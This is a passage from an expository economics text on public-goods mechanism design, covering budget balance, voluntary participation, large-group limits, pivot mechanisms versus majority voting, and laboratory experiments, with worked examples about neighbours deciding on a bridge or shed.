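Bierbrauer and Hellwig assume a finite set of possible values, anonymity in both the decision and the payments, and revenue that at least covers the cost. Honest reporting and resistance to coalitions must hold whatever people believe about one another. Coalitions must be safe from defection by smaller groups within them and cannot use side payments. Even with these limits on coalitions, only voting mechanisms meet the requirements. What people pay can depend only on whether the group provides the good, and that decision can depend only on how many people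 are in favour. For goods with several possible levels, the rules can be more complicated, but they still depend on counts of people and not on how much each person cares.

Their condition alone does not force the budget to balance. Suppose the mechanism in the example charges everyone 1 if the group rejects the project and 4 if the project is built, whatever their values. Bierbrauer and Hellwig point out that no coalition can gain by lying, yet the group wastes 10 whenever it rejects the project.

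Much depends on requiring the mechanism to work for all beliefs. If values were correlated and the designer knew people's beliefs, bets like the one Ana made with Cal could secure the efficient decision even against coalitions. Bierbrauer and Hellwig reject these schemes because a designer cannot be presumed to know people's beliefs.

Voting also depends on the ban on side payments for its safety. Ana could pay Ben 6 to vote for the bridge, which would leave her with 34 and him with 1. An efficient project would then go ahead, at Cal's expense. But if the bridge were worth only 12 to Ana after her share of the cost, the same bribe would still leave her and Ben better off, and the neighbours would build a bridge that costs them 3 more than it is worth.

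### Computing the best balanced mechanism

The theorems above each cover a class of problems. A group with an unusual problem could instead use a computer to find the best balanced mechanism for its own case. Conitzer (2026), in *Open problem*, poses this problem for a small number of people, each with a finite list of possible types whose probabilities are known. The mechanism must be strategy-proof and exactly balanced, and must leave nobody worse off than if they had stayed out.

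If the mechanism may use lotteries, the task is a linear program, which means maximising a weighted sum subject to conditions on other weighted sums. The unknowns are the probability of building and each neighbour's payment, for every combination of types. Three neighbours with ten possible values each give 1,000 combinations, so the program has 1,000 building probabilities and 3,000 payments, with 1,000 conditions for balance, 3,000 for participation and 27,000 for honesty. A computer solves this quickly, but each additional neighbour multiplies the number of combinations by ten.

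Nath and Sandholm used such programs to study how much lotteries can help two people choosing between two options. In the worst case, the best deterministic mechanism loses M and a random sink loses M/2. They proved that with only three possible values per option, no randomised mechanism can guarantee a loss below M/7. Finer grids raised this limit above 0.2M. The best possible mechanism therefore has a worst-case loss between 0.2M and M/2, and its form is unknown.

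Many groups would refuse to settle such matters by lottery. Without lotteries, every probability must be 0 or 1, so the problem is no longer a linear program. In 2015, Conitzer first asked whether a fast method exists, and in 2026 he posted the question on his blog as still open.

A solution to the main version soon followed. Conitzer recounts in *Even more on AI and math* that his colleague Ryan O'Donnell gave the problem to the AI model ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and suggested that it first try to prove the problem NP-hard. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also yield fast methods for a huge family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The model found a proof on its first attempt, in just under an hour. Conitzer found the seven-page proof hard to follow and wrote a two-page proof of a slightly stronger result. His own earlier attempt with the same model, described in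 *More on AI and math*, had made only partial progress.

Exact balance makes the problem hard. If payments may go to an outsider and do not count as a loss, the pivot mechanism is the best choice, so no search is needed. Conitzer and Sandholm (2002), in *Complexity of Mechanism Design*, had shown that finding the best deterministic mechanism without any payments is also NP-hard. Conitzer's statement of the problem lists several variants, such as requiring honesty only on average, or allowing a surplus and counting it as a loss, and his account of the solution leaves them open.

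## Can people be free to stay out?

Several of the mechanisms so far, including the pivot mechanism and the Groves–Ledyard rules, have left Cal worse off than he would be with no project. If he is free to refuse to take part, the group has to offer him better terms, and someone has to pay for them.

How much better the terms must be depends on when he may refuse.

- Ex ante: Cal decides before he knows what the project is worth to him. He joins if he expects to gain on average over all the values he might turn out to have.
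- Interim: he knows his own value but not the others'. He joins if he expects to gain given that value.
- Ex post: he may walk away after everyone has reported, so he must never lose.

A mechanism that meets the ex post constraint also meets the interim one, and a mechanism that meets the interim constraint also meets the ex ante one. In the usual model, anyone who stays out pays nothing and the project does not go ahead, so staying out amounts to a veto. (Drexl and Kleiner's abstainers had no such veto.)

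A government that pays for bridges out of taxes avoids all three constraints, because it collects from Cal whether he agrees or not. Economists who accept compulsion can therefore use the balanced mechanisms described earlier. Anyone who doesn't must give something up to let people refuse, and a small example shows exactly how much.

### What consent costs two people

Ana and Ben are thinking of buying a shed to share, which costs 1. Each values it at some amount between 0 and 1, with all amounts equally likely and the two values independent. Buying is efficient when the values add up to at least 1. This happens half the time, and the average gain when it does is 1/3, so the expected gain is 1/6.

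With equal cost shares and the expected-externality transfer, the budget balances and they buy exactly when they should. Someone with a value of a then expects a utility of

a²/2 − 1/12.

Before knowing her value, Ana expects to gain 1/12, half of the total, so the ex ante constraint holds. But the interim constraint fails, because anyone with a value below about 0.41 expects to lose, and someone with a value of 0 expects to lose 1/12.

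No other transfers can fix this without outside money. If Ana's value is a, an efficient rule buys the shed with probability a, the chance that Ben's value is at least 1 − a. Her expected utility must rise with her value at exactly this rate, or she would gain by reporting a slightly higher or lower value. Her expected utility is therefore a²/2 plus a constant, which cannot be negative if she is to join when her value is 0. The average of a²/2 is 1/6, so Ana and Ben must each expect at least 1/6, or 1/3 together. The shed's expected benefit net of its cost is only 1/6, so an outsider must supply at least the other 1/6.

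Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved the general result for a buyer and a seller, and the shed is equivalent to one of their cases. Let Ben be the buyer, and replace Ana with a seller who values the object at 1 − a. Trade then yields a gain of b − (1 − a) = a + b − 1, the same as building the shed, and paying half the cost corresponds to trading at a price of 1/2. Myerson and Satterthwaite assumed that the two values are independent, that each has positive density over a whole interval, and that the two intervals overlap. Under these conditions, no mechanism that is honest on average and meets the interim constraint produces a trade whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does, unless someone subsidises it.

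### The best they can do without a subsidy

If nobody will pay the 1/6, Ana and Ben have to pass up some purchases worth making. Whatever the decision rule, the mechanism can collect from Ana at most the average of 2a − 1 over the cases in which they buy, and from Ben the average of 2b − 1. These amounts must cover the cost of 1, so their values must add up to at least 1.5 on average when they buy. Under the efficient rule the average is only 4/3. Dropping the purchases with the smallest gains raises the average, which reaches 1.5 if they buy only when their values add up to at least 1.25. They then buy 9 times in 32, with an average gain of 1/2, for an expected gain of 9/64.

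A simple game achieves this. Ana and Ben each offer a sum of money. If the offers add up to at least 1, they buy the shed and split any excess equally. Otherwise they keep their money. This is the shed version of a bargaining game by Chatterjee and Samuelson, in which a buyer and a seller each name a price and trade at the average if the buyer's is higher. In equilibrium, each offers 1/12 plus two-thirds of their value, so they buy the shed exactly when their values add up to at least 1.25. The budget balances whatever they offer. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no equilibrium of any voluntary bargaining game does better on average for these values.

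Most people offer less than their true value, and each person's best offer depends on what they expect the other to do. If Ana and Ben want honesty to be a dominant strategy, they can fix their shares at one half each and buy only if both agree. Both values are at least 1/2 in a quarter of cases, and the average gain in those cases is again 1/2, so the expected gain is 1/8.

| Arrangement | When they buy | Expected gain | Part of the first-best |
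| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Efficient purchase, nobody may refuse | Values sum to at least 1 | 1/6 | 100% |
| Best balanced and voluntary mechanism | Values sum to at least 1.25 | 9/64 | 84% |
| Fixed shares of one half | Both values are at least 1/2 | 1/8 | 75% |
| Firm that maximises its profit | Values sum to at least 1.5 | 1/12, half of it profit | 50% |

Werner Güth and Martin Hellwig solved the problem for public goods in general in 1986. Suppose i's value θ_i has density f_i and a probability F_i(θ_i) of being at or below θ_i. The most the group can collect from i is the average, over the cases in which it builds, of

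ψ_i(θ_i) = θ_i − (1 − F_i(θ_i)) / f_i(θ_i),

which is 2θ_i − 1 for the shed. The group should build when the sum of θ_i + λψ_i(θ_i) is at least (1 + λ) times the cost. The number λ measures how hard it is to raise the money. At λ = 0 the rule is the efficient one, and for the shed λ is 1/2. As λ grows without limit, the rule becomes that of a firm interested only in profit.

### When values come with gaps

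The proof uses every value between 0 and 1, because it requires that no one gain by reporting a neighbouring value instead of their own. If only a few values are possible, the impossibility can disappear. Myerson and Satterthwaite give the example of a seller whose value is 1 or 4 and a buyer whose value is 0 or 3, each equally likely. They should trade only when the seller's value is 1 and the buyer's is 3, and with a fixed price of 2 they trade only in that case.

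Participation can also be voluntary for the pair whose net values were 3 or −1. Under the expected-externality transfer, a person with −1 expects to lose 0.25, but this loss disappears if a person with 3 pays a person with −1 a transfer of 1 instead of 0.5.

| True value | Report | Utility if the other has 3 | Utility if the other has −1 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
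| 3 | −1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 3 | −1 | −2 | −1.5 |

Honesty is still best on average, the transfers sum to zero, and they build whenever they should. A person whose value is −1 now never loses, so even the ex post constraint holds. Any payment between 1 and 1.5, inclusive, would keep people honest and willing to take part. Above 1.5, a person whose value is 3 would do better on average by claiming −1.

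This escape fails if every value between −1 and 3 has even a small positive density, because Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem then applies again. Whether real values have such gaps depends on the project. A neighbour might have one of two values depending on whether they own a boat that the bridge would block, but the value people place on a shorter walk probably varies continuously.

### Fixed shares

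Suppose Ana and Ben want a rule that makes honesty a dominant strategy and never leaves either of them worse off. Suppose the rule also has them buy the shed, which costs 1, whenever one of them values it at 0.9 and the other at 0.2. They must then also buy it when both value it at 0.9. In that case Ana can pay at most 0.2, because she could have reported 0.2 and still got the shed for at most that price. The same is true of Ben, so together they pay at most 0.4, which doesn't cover the cost.

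Kuzmics and Steg (2016) used this reasoning to characterise the possible mechanisms in *On public good provision mechanisms with dominant strategies and balanced budget*. When honesty is a dominant strategy, each person pays the lowest value they could have reported with the project still being built, plus a term that their own report cannot change. If this extra term is zero, so that a person with the lowest possible value always comes out even, then no one's payment can rise as the others' values rise. Since payments must add up to the cost whenever the group builds, no one's payment can fall either. Each person therefore pays a fixed share, and the group builds only if everyone's value is at least as large as their share.

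Some mechanisms outside this form meet the same requirements. Suppose the bridge again costs 90, Ana, Ben and Cal can each have any value from 0 to 100, and the group builds it when Ana's and Ben's values add up to at least 150. Ana pays 150 minus Ben's value, and Ben pays 150 minus Ana's. Cal has no say and receives whatever is left after the bridge is paid for. With values of 90 and 80, Ana pays 70, Ben pays 60 and Cal gets 40. But fixed shares of 45, 45 and 0 would build the bridge in all these cases and in many others where it is worth building. More generally, Kuzmics and Steg prove that for any deterministic mechanism that is voluntary ex post, strategy-proof and free of deficits, some set of fixed shares gives at least as high an expected total.

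The result also covers negative values. For instance, a landowner who wants to build on a forest would pay a fixed fee, split among the neighbours in fixed amounts, and building would go ahead only if the owner and every neighbour agreed. Fixed shares are easy to run, but somebody has to choose them without knowing the values. If the neighbours value the bridge at 70, 25 and 20, it gets built with shares of 55, 20 and 15 but not with equal shares of 30.

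Letting money leave the group, or "burning" it, could in principle allow better decisions. *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* (Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker, 2026) shows that for a buyer and a seller this depends on whether the mechanism may use lotteries. Burning money never helps if honesty need only be best on average and values are independent, because the group can rearrange the payments to keep the money. It also never helps a deterministic strategy-proof mechanism. If a strategy-proof mechanism may instead trade with some probability, the buyer and seller can face different prices. For some distributions of values, their expected gain, after subtracting the burned money, can then be arbitrarily many times what any fixed price achieves. But the paper also proves that no such mechanism guarantees a fixed fraction of the first-best gain for all distributions, while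 some balanced mechanisms in which honesty is best only on average do.

### Large groups

Suppose ten thousand people are considering a bridge that costs 4,000. Each person's value θ_i is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, so the bridge is worth about 5,000 in total and they should almost always build it. If everyone must be willing to take part and to report their value honestly, the most they can collect on average is the expected sum of everyone's 2θ_i − 1, counted as zero when they don't build. This sum has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 58, so even if they built only when it was positive, they could collect only about 23 on average. That must cover the expected cost, which is 4,000 times the probability of building, so they can build with a probability of at most about 0.6%.

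A person will pay more than the minimum only if a lower report might stop the project, which is rarely the case in a large group. Mailath and Postlewaite proved in 1990 that when the cost grows in proportion to the group, the probability of provision goes to zero under any mechanism that makes honest reporting optimal on average, is voluntary at the interim stage and runs no deficit. Rob had found the same in 1989 for a profit-seeking firm. *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (2026) obtains a similar result for a mechanism chosen for its robustness, when each person has either a high or a low value. The probability of provision goes to zero as the group grows if the fraction of people with the high value stays at or below some fixed level under 100%.

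Xi and Xie (2021) show in *Strength in Numbers* that the outcome depends on how fast the cost grows with the size of the group. The amount a group can collect grows with the square root of its size, so provision becomes improbable if the cost grows faster than that. If the cost grows more slowly, a simple mechanism does nearly as well as the first-best in large groups. The project is built when the total of the reported values exceeds its expected level minus a margin, and each person pays the lowest value they could have reported and still got the project built. Reporting honestly is a dominant strategy, nobody ever loses, and the designer needs to know only each person's average value, not the whole distribution.

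Suppose a bridge for ten thousand people costs only 10. By a normal approximation, the mechanism breaks even on average if it builds when reported values total at least about 4,961. It therefore rejects a bridge worth nearly 5,000 about 9% of the time, because otherwise nobody would have a reason to pay. Even when the group builds, the total usually exceeds the threshold by more than 1, so no single report matters and nobody pays anything. About once in 180 cases, the total exceeds the threshold by less than 1, and the group then collects some 1,700 on average. Because the budget balances only on average, somebody must advance the cost almost every time the bridge is built. For the budget to balance exactly while honesty remains a dominant strategy, each person's share of the cost would have to be fixed in advance. With equal shares of 0.001, everyone would agree to build only about once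 in 22,000 cases.

*Efficient Bilateral Trade* recounts many studies which found that trade in private goods, by contrast, becomes efficient as the number of buyers and sellers grows. A buyer who understates the value of a house may lose it to another buyer, but nobody can shut one neighbour out of a bridge that the others have built.

All these results assume that people's values are independent. Xi and Xie note that Kosenok and Severinov showed in 2008 that a designer who knows how values are correlated can achieve efficiency, budget balance and voluntary participation together. The method resembles Ana's bet on Ben's report, and the same objections apply.

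### What happens if someone says no

In the cases so far, one refusal stops the project. Hans Peter Grüner has argued that in a democracy the realistic alternative is often a majority vote with equal cost shares, and that everyone may then consent to a balanced and efficient mechanism.

Ana and Ben will both accept the mechanism if a rejection by either one means that they vote on the shed, split the cost equally if they buy it, and toss a coin if they disagree. Someone who values the shed at 0 expects to lose 1/8 from the vote, because they may have to pay half the cost. They expect to lose only 1/12 under the expected-externality transfer, so they accept. Someone who values it at 1 expects to gain 3/8 from the vote and 5/12 from the mechanism. People with any value in between also expect to do better under the mechanism, by at least 1/96. Together, the pair expects the full surplus of 1/6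 instead of the 1/8 from the vote, without outside money.

This result depends on breaking ties with a coin toss, however. If a tied vote always means no shed, a person with a value of 0 expects to gain nothing from the vote and demands as much as before. If a tie always means buying, the problem is instead the person with a value of 1, who is sure to get the shed for 1/2. Either way, the subsidy needed is again 1/6. Grüner's reply also relies on compulsion at an earlier stage, since people who lose the vote can be made to pay for something they do not want.

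Ownership can also change what people get by staying out. *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, 1987) studies partners who want to give a jointly owned asset to whoever values it most. Suppose Ana and Ben already own the shed, and each values sole ownership at an amount spread evenly between 0 and 1. If one of them owns all of it, this is Myerson and Satterthwaite's trade, which needs an average subsidy of 1/6. If each owns half, the shed can go to whoever values it more, with both taking part voluntarily, and leave an average surplus of 1/12. A half-owner does not know in advance whether he will buy or sell, so he has less to gain by overstating or understating his value.

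### Joining early, and capping the deficit

Another reply is to have people decide whether to join at the ex ante stage, before they learn their values. Jagadeesan and Tordjman (2025), in *Ex-Ante Individually Rational Trade*, found that a buyer and a seller who commit at that stage can trade efficiently, with honesty as a dominant strategy and without ever running a deficit, if the buyer's median value is at least as high as the seller's.

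*The Fiscal Limits of Efficient Trade* (Le, Hämäläinen and Barilla, 2026) extends this result. When people already know their values, a subsidy is unavoidable on average, and the paper examines how large it can become in the worst case. If Ana and Ben may refuse even ex post, an efficient and strategy-proof mechanism essentially has to charge each of them only the part of the cost that the other's value doesn't cover. When both values are 1, both pay nothing, and the outsider pays the whole cost of 1.

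With interim participation, the largest deficit falls to 1/4. For the shed, the pivot mechanism with equal cost shares achieves this when each person also receives a fixed payment of 1/8. The payment offsets the 1/8 that someone with a value of 0 would expect to lose under the pivot mechanism alone. Since the pivot mechanism never runs a deficit, the outsider never pays more than the two payments, which total 1/4. The pivot taxes bring in 1/12 on average, so the average subsidy is still 1/4 − 1/12 = 1/6.

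No efficient mechanism that keeps honesty dominant can have a deficit ceiling below 1/4. Under any Groves mechanism, the deficit for the shed is the gain from buying minus a charge to Ana that depends only on Ben's value and a charge to Ben that depends only on Ana's. Interim participation requires each charge to average at most zero. If the two values are always equal, with every common value equally likely, the charges still average at most zero because each depends on a single value, but the gain averages 1/4. The deficit therefore averages at least 1/4 over these cases, so it must be at least 1/4 in one of them.

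The same ceiling protects the outsider against collusion, because it holds for every pair of reports, honest or not. Le and colleagues found comparable improvements in larger markets. For two buyers and one seller with evenly spread values, the worst deficit falls from 1 to about 0.24, while the average deficit is 1/6.

They also applied the method to public goods with any number of people. If people join ex ante and their expected values add up to at least the cost, an efficient, strategy-proof mechanism exists that never runs a deficit. The shed just meets this condition because the expected values add up to exactly 1, its cost. Without a charge for joining, Ana and Ben would each expect to gain 1/6, so each will accept a charge of up to that amount. Charging both of them 1/6 brings in 1/3, which covers the deficit of at most 1/4 and leaves a surplus of at least 1/12.

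If the designer returns that guaranteed 1/12 in equal fixed payments, the result is the plain pivot mechanism. It still loses 1/12 on average, half of the expected gain, and by the argument with equal values, no efficient, strategy-proof mechanism without deficits can lose less. Ana and Ben would do better with fixed shares of one half, which yield 1/8. If they are willing to rely on beliefs, they can get the whole 1/6 by joining early under the expected-externality transfer.

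Having people join before they know their values works only if they cannot leave later. Once Ana learns her value, she would quit the expected-externality mechanism if it is below 0.41, and the pivot mechanism if it is below 1/2. A housing association can hold its members to rules they accepted when they moved in, but it is too late for such a promise to help neighbours who already know how much they value the bridge.

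## Which costs more, burned money or wrong decisions?

A group that keeps honesty as a dominant strategy can use the pivot mechanism and burn the taxes, or it can vote and sometimes make the wrong decision. Economists have disagreed since the 1970s about which loss is larger, partly because some compare the burned money with the group's spending, others with the number of members, and others with the gain from deciding well.

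### One taxpayer's bill

Tideman and Tullock (1976), in *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices*, argued that the burned money is so small that these excess revenues "deserve to be ignored". They considered a public good whose quantity can vary. Someone whose value for an extra unit differs from their cost share changes the quantity from what the others would choose, and the others' loss grows with the square of that difference. In a group of N people, the difference is typically about 1/N of the price. Each person's tax, which equals the loss to the others, is then about 1/N² of total spending. All N taxes together are about 1/N of total spending, or one person's ordinary share of the cost. Tideman and Tullock put the total at about $2,000 for the annual United States federal budget.

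Sinn (1986), in *Sufficient Conditions for a Vanishing Clarke Tax*, proved more generally that Clarke taxes approach zero as a share of spending as the group grows, unless people's marginal values or cost shares also become much more unequal.

In the neighbours' lamp example, the burned money also shrinks relative to the gain as the group grows. Suppose n neighbours choose the number of lamps and split the cost equally, with K lamps costing nK²/2. Their values per lamp are independent, with an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 3. The pivot taxes average 4.5 in total whether there are three neighbours or a thousand, while the first-best gain averages 58.5 for three neighbours and about 18,000 for a thousand.

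Yes-or-no decisions are different because the taxes can exceed the gain from choosing correctly. In Tideman and Tullock's example, two voters would pay 30 and 40 to have option A, and a third would pay 60 to have option B. The group chooses A, which is worth 10 more than B, and the two winners pay taxes of 20 and 30. The group burns 50 to gain 10, though a majority vote would also have chosen A, without any taxes. Tideman and Tullock attribute the high taxes to the small number of voters and expect them to be tiny in a large group.

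### A decision that could go either way

Suppose n people must decide whether to carry out a project, and their net values for it are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, so the project is as likely to be worth doing as not.

Under the pivot mechanism, a person's utility is the best total the group can reach with that person, minus the best total the others could reach without them. If G(n) is the average first-best gain for n people, the group therefore keeps

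n × [G(n) − G(n − 1)]

on average. The sum of n independent values with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ is roughly normal, with a standard deviation of σ√n. The group gains that sum when it is positive and nothing otherwise, so

G(n) ≈ σ√n / √(2π).

For values between −1 and 1, σ is 0.577 and G(n) is about 0.230√n. When n grows by 1%, √n grows by about 0.5%, so n times the amount the last person adds to G(n) is half of G(n). The taxes take the other half, about 0.115√n.

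A majority vote ignores how much each person stands to gain or lose. Supporters gain 1/2 on average and opponents lose 1/2, so when a project passes, its expected value is half the margin of votes. The margin has a standard deviation of √n, so the average gain from voting is about 0.199√n, or 87% of the first-best gain.

The table also includes the arrangement in which one person, the sink, has no say and receives the others' pivot taxes.

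| People | First-best gain | Pivot taxes, total | Pivot taxes, per head | Kept by pivot mechanism | Kept by majority vote | Kept with a sink |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.406 | 0.188 | 0.063 | 54% | 92% | 82% |
| 10 | 0.732 | 0.360 | 0.036 | 51% | 84% | 95% |
| 100 | 2.30 | 1.15 | 0.012 | 50% | 86% | 99.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 230 | 115 | 0.0001 | 50% | 87% | almost 100% |

As the group grows, the tax per head shrinks toward zero, but the total tax grows with the square root of the group's size, and the group still burns about half of the gain. Green, Kohlberg and Laffont (1976) discovered the square-root growth in *Partial Equilibrium Approach to the Free-Rider Problem*. They took the vanishing tax per head as evidence that the imbalance is not a serious flaw in large groups.

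Some later summaries are more optimistic than this case allows. Córdoba and Hammond (1998), in *Asymptotically Strategy-Proof Walrasian Exchange*, report that Green and Laffont proved that both the tax per head and the expected total go to zero. They also report that Rob (1982), in *Asymptotic efficiency of the demand revealing mechanism*, extended the result to more general distributions. But as Drexl and Kleiner describe the theorem, the total goes to zero only if the average value differs from zero.

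Hellwig proves that a surplus becomes rare as a group and the cost of its project grow in proportion. The average surplus can still keep rising. In the example with a million people, someone pays a tax only if the total net value lies between −1 and 1, which happens about once in 720 decisions. The taxes then total about 83,000 on average. The group burns this money when the decision hardly matters, because the two options differ in value by less than 1.

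Large groups may be able to keep the money if they accept slightly less than full honesty. Tideman and Tullock suggested that dividing the taxes equally would distort reports very little with more than about 100 voters. Green and colleagues proved a version of this, assuming each person believes the others' values follow a normal distribution centred on zero. As the group grows, each person's best report approaches the truth, and the probability of a correct decision approaches one. Someone who overstates their value raises the taxes on opponents if the project fails but lowers the taxes on supporters if it passes, so the effects on the rebate nearly cancel. Honesty is no longer a dominant strategy, however, and the argument depends on what people believe about one another.

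### What could reverse the ranking

Whether majority voting beats the pivot mechanism, and by how much, depends on how much the strength of people's feelings varies. In a large group with values symmetric around zero, the vote keeps a share of the first-best surplus equal to the average absolute value divided by the standard deviation of members' values. The pivot mechanism keeps half, whatever the shape of the distribution. If some members have values spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the rest barely care but vote anyway, the vote does better only when more than a third of the members care. If those who barely care stay at home, the vote again keeps 87%.

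A sink does better than either for most group sizes. Hashimoto and Shiozawa (2016), in *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Mechanisms for Public Decision with Money*, simulated groups of three to ten people and concluded that choosing the sink at random gives the highest expected total among the strategy-proof mechanisms they compared. Exact calculation for evenly spread values supports this, except that the vote does better for groups of three and, by only 0.002, for groups of five.

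Hashimoto and Shiozawa also studied what happens when a group grows by copying its members. The loss with a random sink always shrinks to zero, while the losses of the vote and the pivot mechanism can grow without limit. For example, if three people have values of 3, −1 and −1, the vote rejects a total gain of 1, so a thousand copies of the group lose 1,000. The pivot mechanism's loss grows without limit only if the values sum to exactly zero, because otherwise no single person can change the decision once there are enough copies.

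### When the average is not zero

If people gain from the project on average, the expected total value grows in proportion to n while its standard deviation grows only in proportion to √n, so a large group is almost certain to want the project. The table gives the losses in a large group for different expected totals, with those totals measured in standard deviations of the total. Values are again spread evenly over an interval of width 2, and the vote uses the best threshold.

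| Expected total | Pivot taxes, share of first-best | Loss from voting | Loss from building without asking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 13% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 7% | 28% |
| 1 | 11% | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 1.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 0.07% | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Both the burned money and the cost of wrong decisions shrink quickly as the expected total moves away from zero. Once it is more than about 0.6 standard deviations from zero, the group does better by following its prior expectation than by running the pivot mechanism, because the taxes exceed what the group gains from asking members for their valuations. Green and colleagues recognised that a large group with a known, non-zero average hardly needs a mechanism, so they considered an average of zero the most important case in practice.

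Asking people for their values is also useful under Hellwig's common shocks. Suppose the average value is unknown and lies between −0.5 and 0.5, with individual values spread evenly within 1 of it. The total net value is then spread over a range of about n, and taxes arise only when it lies between −1 and 1, which happens with probability about 2/n. When taxes do arise, they average about n/12. Expected total taxes are therefore about 1/6 whatever the group's size, while the first-best gain is about n/8. A group of a thousand people burns 0.17 out of 125, as Tideman and Tullock would have predicted. A majority vote loses the same 1/6, so neither method has an advantage here. The pivot mechanism does better if the shock changes how much people care but not how many are in favour.

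Drexl and Kleiner reply to Tideman and Tullock that small taxes in large groups do not make the pivot mechanism better than voting, because the best voting rule also approaches the first-best outcome as the group grows. They add that Ledyard found in 2006 that the pivot mechanism does better than simple majority voting in large populations if the distribution of values is lopsided enough.

### Why an anonymous group cannot pay the taxes back

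If the group could return most of the taxes, the pivot mechanism would easily be the better choice. But Drexl and Kleiner proved, as a step toward their voting theorem, that a group making a yes-or-no decision cannot return any of them if it never runs a deficit, treats members alike in the decision and lets anyone abstain. A negative rebate would drive away someone who does not care about the decision, and a positive one would cause a deficit when nobody owes a charge.

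The rebate rules that guarantee a high share of the first-best avoid this conclusion by not letting people abstain. At the neighbours' true values, the optimal rule for three people pays Ben 8.33. If Ben valued the bridge at 70, as Ana does, the rule would pay Ana and Ben 8.33 each and collect the 16.67 from Cal, whose report does not affect the decision. Cal already loses 10 from the bridge, so the charge would raise his loss to 26.67, and he would abstain if he could.

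Guo states that the ban on deficits is the only constraint in this line of work, but forcing people to take part does not guarantee a good average result. For three people with net values spread evenly between −1 and 1, the optimal worst-case rebate rule burns 0.458 on average, more than the first-best gain of 0.406. The pivot mechanism burns 0.188, and a majority vote loses 0.031 through wrong decisions. The rebate rule protects the group against rare disasters, such as one enthusiast overriding everyone else, but it loses money in ordinary cases.

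Guo's 2026 proof that the guarantee can approach 100% in large groups does not settle the comparison with voting, because its first-best includes the money saved by not building. Suppose 10,000 people each value a project at between 0 and 2, and it costs 10,000. Guo's first-best is then slightly more than 10,000, but deciding well adds only about 23 to what the group would have without the project. The plain pivot mechanism burns about 11.5 on average, which is 0.1% of Guo's first-best but half of the gain from deciding well. A guarantee of 99% would allow a loss of 100, more than four times that gain. As the group grows, the gain as a share of Guo's first-best shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, while the proven limit on the loss shrinks only in proportion to 1/log log n. The proof therefore does not show that a large group keeps any of the gain from a close decision.

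### What a group would have to find out

Tideman's trial of the pivot mechanism in college fraternities provides a little evidence from real groups. According to *Clarke-Groves-Tideman-Tullock "perfect" scheme for voting-with-money*, the mechanism led to a different decision from plain voting about 10% of the time and raised the members' reported benefit by about 2.25%, but the taxes came to 3.04%. This fits the pattern for small groups, although Tideman could not have known whether members had colluded.

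For any particular group, the expected total measured in standard deviations matters most. This is the average net value divided by the standard deviation of values, times √n. A survey can settle the decision only when this number is far from zero. If 400 of a town's 10,000 residents answer honestly, the survey estimates it with a standard error of about 5. An estimate of 15 means the town should build, while an estimate of 3 leaves the question open.

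When a decision is close, the stakes per person shrink as the group grows. If values have a standard deviation of $100 and an average of zero, a perfect decision is worth about $4,000 to a town of 10,000, or 40 cents each. For a committee of ten it is worth about $13 each, and pivot taxes would take half of that. The choice between burning money and deciding wrongly matters more to committees and housing associations than to nations, unless a common shock makes the average uncertain.

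The group also needs to know how much members differ in how strongly they care, since the vote can do worse than the pivot mechanism when a few members care far more than everyone else. If members can abstain and the group insists on treating everyone equally, it has to compare the vote with a pivot mechanism without rebates. If it is willing to give one person no say, a sink usually does better than both.

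## Do people in experiments reach the balanced and efficient outcome?

Comparing burned money with wrong decisions assumes that people report honestly whenever honesty is best for them. The Groves–Ledyard rules and the Lindahl mechanisms also assume that members can find an equilibrium without knowing one another's values. Economists have tested both assumptions in the laboratory. They tell each subject what the public good is worth to them in money, and pay subjects according to what they earn under the mechanism. Because the experimenters set these values, they know the efficient decision and can measure how much of the gain a group gets.

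### Honest reports under the pivot mechanism

Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac (2000), in *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods*, gave subjects positive or negative values for a yes-or-no project and had them play the pivot mechanism. Healy (2005), in *Learning Dynamics for Mechanism Design*, writes that only 10% of the reports were truthful and that 13 of the 20 subjects never reported their true value. Attiyeh and colleagues found that the losses from untruthful reports were much larger than they had expected, and concluded that the mechanism did not deserve further practical consideration.

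Mori and Kawagoe (2001) blamed the way the mechanism rewards honesty, because in any particular case some lies do just as well as the truth. For example, Ben's true net value for the bridge is −5. If Ana and Cal report 40 and −10, Ben gets the same result from any report above −30: the group builds, he loses 5 and he pays no tax. He would learn that −25 is a bad report only if the others' reports were different. If Ana reported 20, reporting −25 would stop the bridge and cost him a tax of 10.

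Such a lie costs Ben nothing but raises Ana's tax from 15 to 35, leaving the group 10 worse off than if it had built nothing.

When Mori and Kawagoe gave subjects a payoff table for comparing reports across many cases, the share of honest reports rose to 47%. In later Japanese experiments, a detailed table again helped a lot, but practice at calculating payoffs made hardly any difference.

People learn to report honestly more easily when every lie lowers their payoff. *Secure Implementation Experiments* (Saijo, Cason and Sjostrom, 2003) compared strategy-proof mechanisms that have additional Nash equilibria in which people lie with ones that don't. According to Healy, about half of the pairs reported honestly under the yes-or-no pivot mechanism, compared with 81% when the pair chose an amount and each person reported a single number, so that any lie changed the amount.

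Groups that understand the mechanism could still collude against it. In *The pivotal mechanism revisited*, subjects knew everyone's preferences and one subgroup had a simple way to collude, but there was little collusion unless members of a subgroup could talk to each other. This is somewhat reassuring for a large town, though neighbours there could still talk and collude.

*The pivotal mechanism versus the voluntary contribution mechanism* compares the two mechanisms in an experiment on a yes-or-no project. Voluntary contributions produced more total surplus and did better at leaving nobody worse off, while the two mechanisms led to the right decision about equally often. An earlier version, *The Pivotal Mechanism Versus the Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (2018), reported that the pivotal mechanism led to better decisions but that contributions were more efficient overall. Subjects in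 this experiment knew one another's values, but mechanisms that elicit honest reports are most useful when people do not.

### How large the Groves–Ledyard penalty should be

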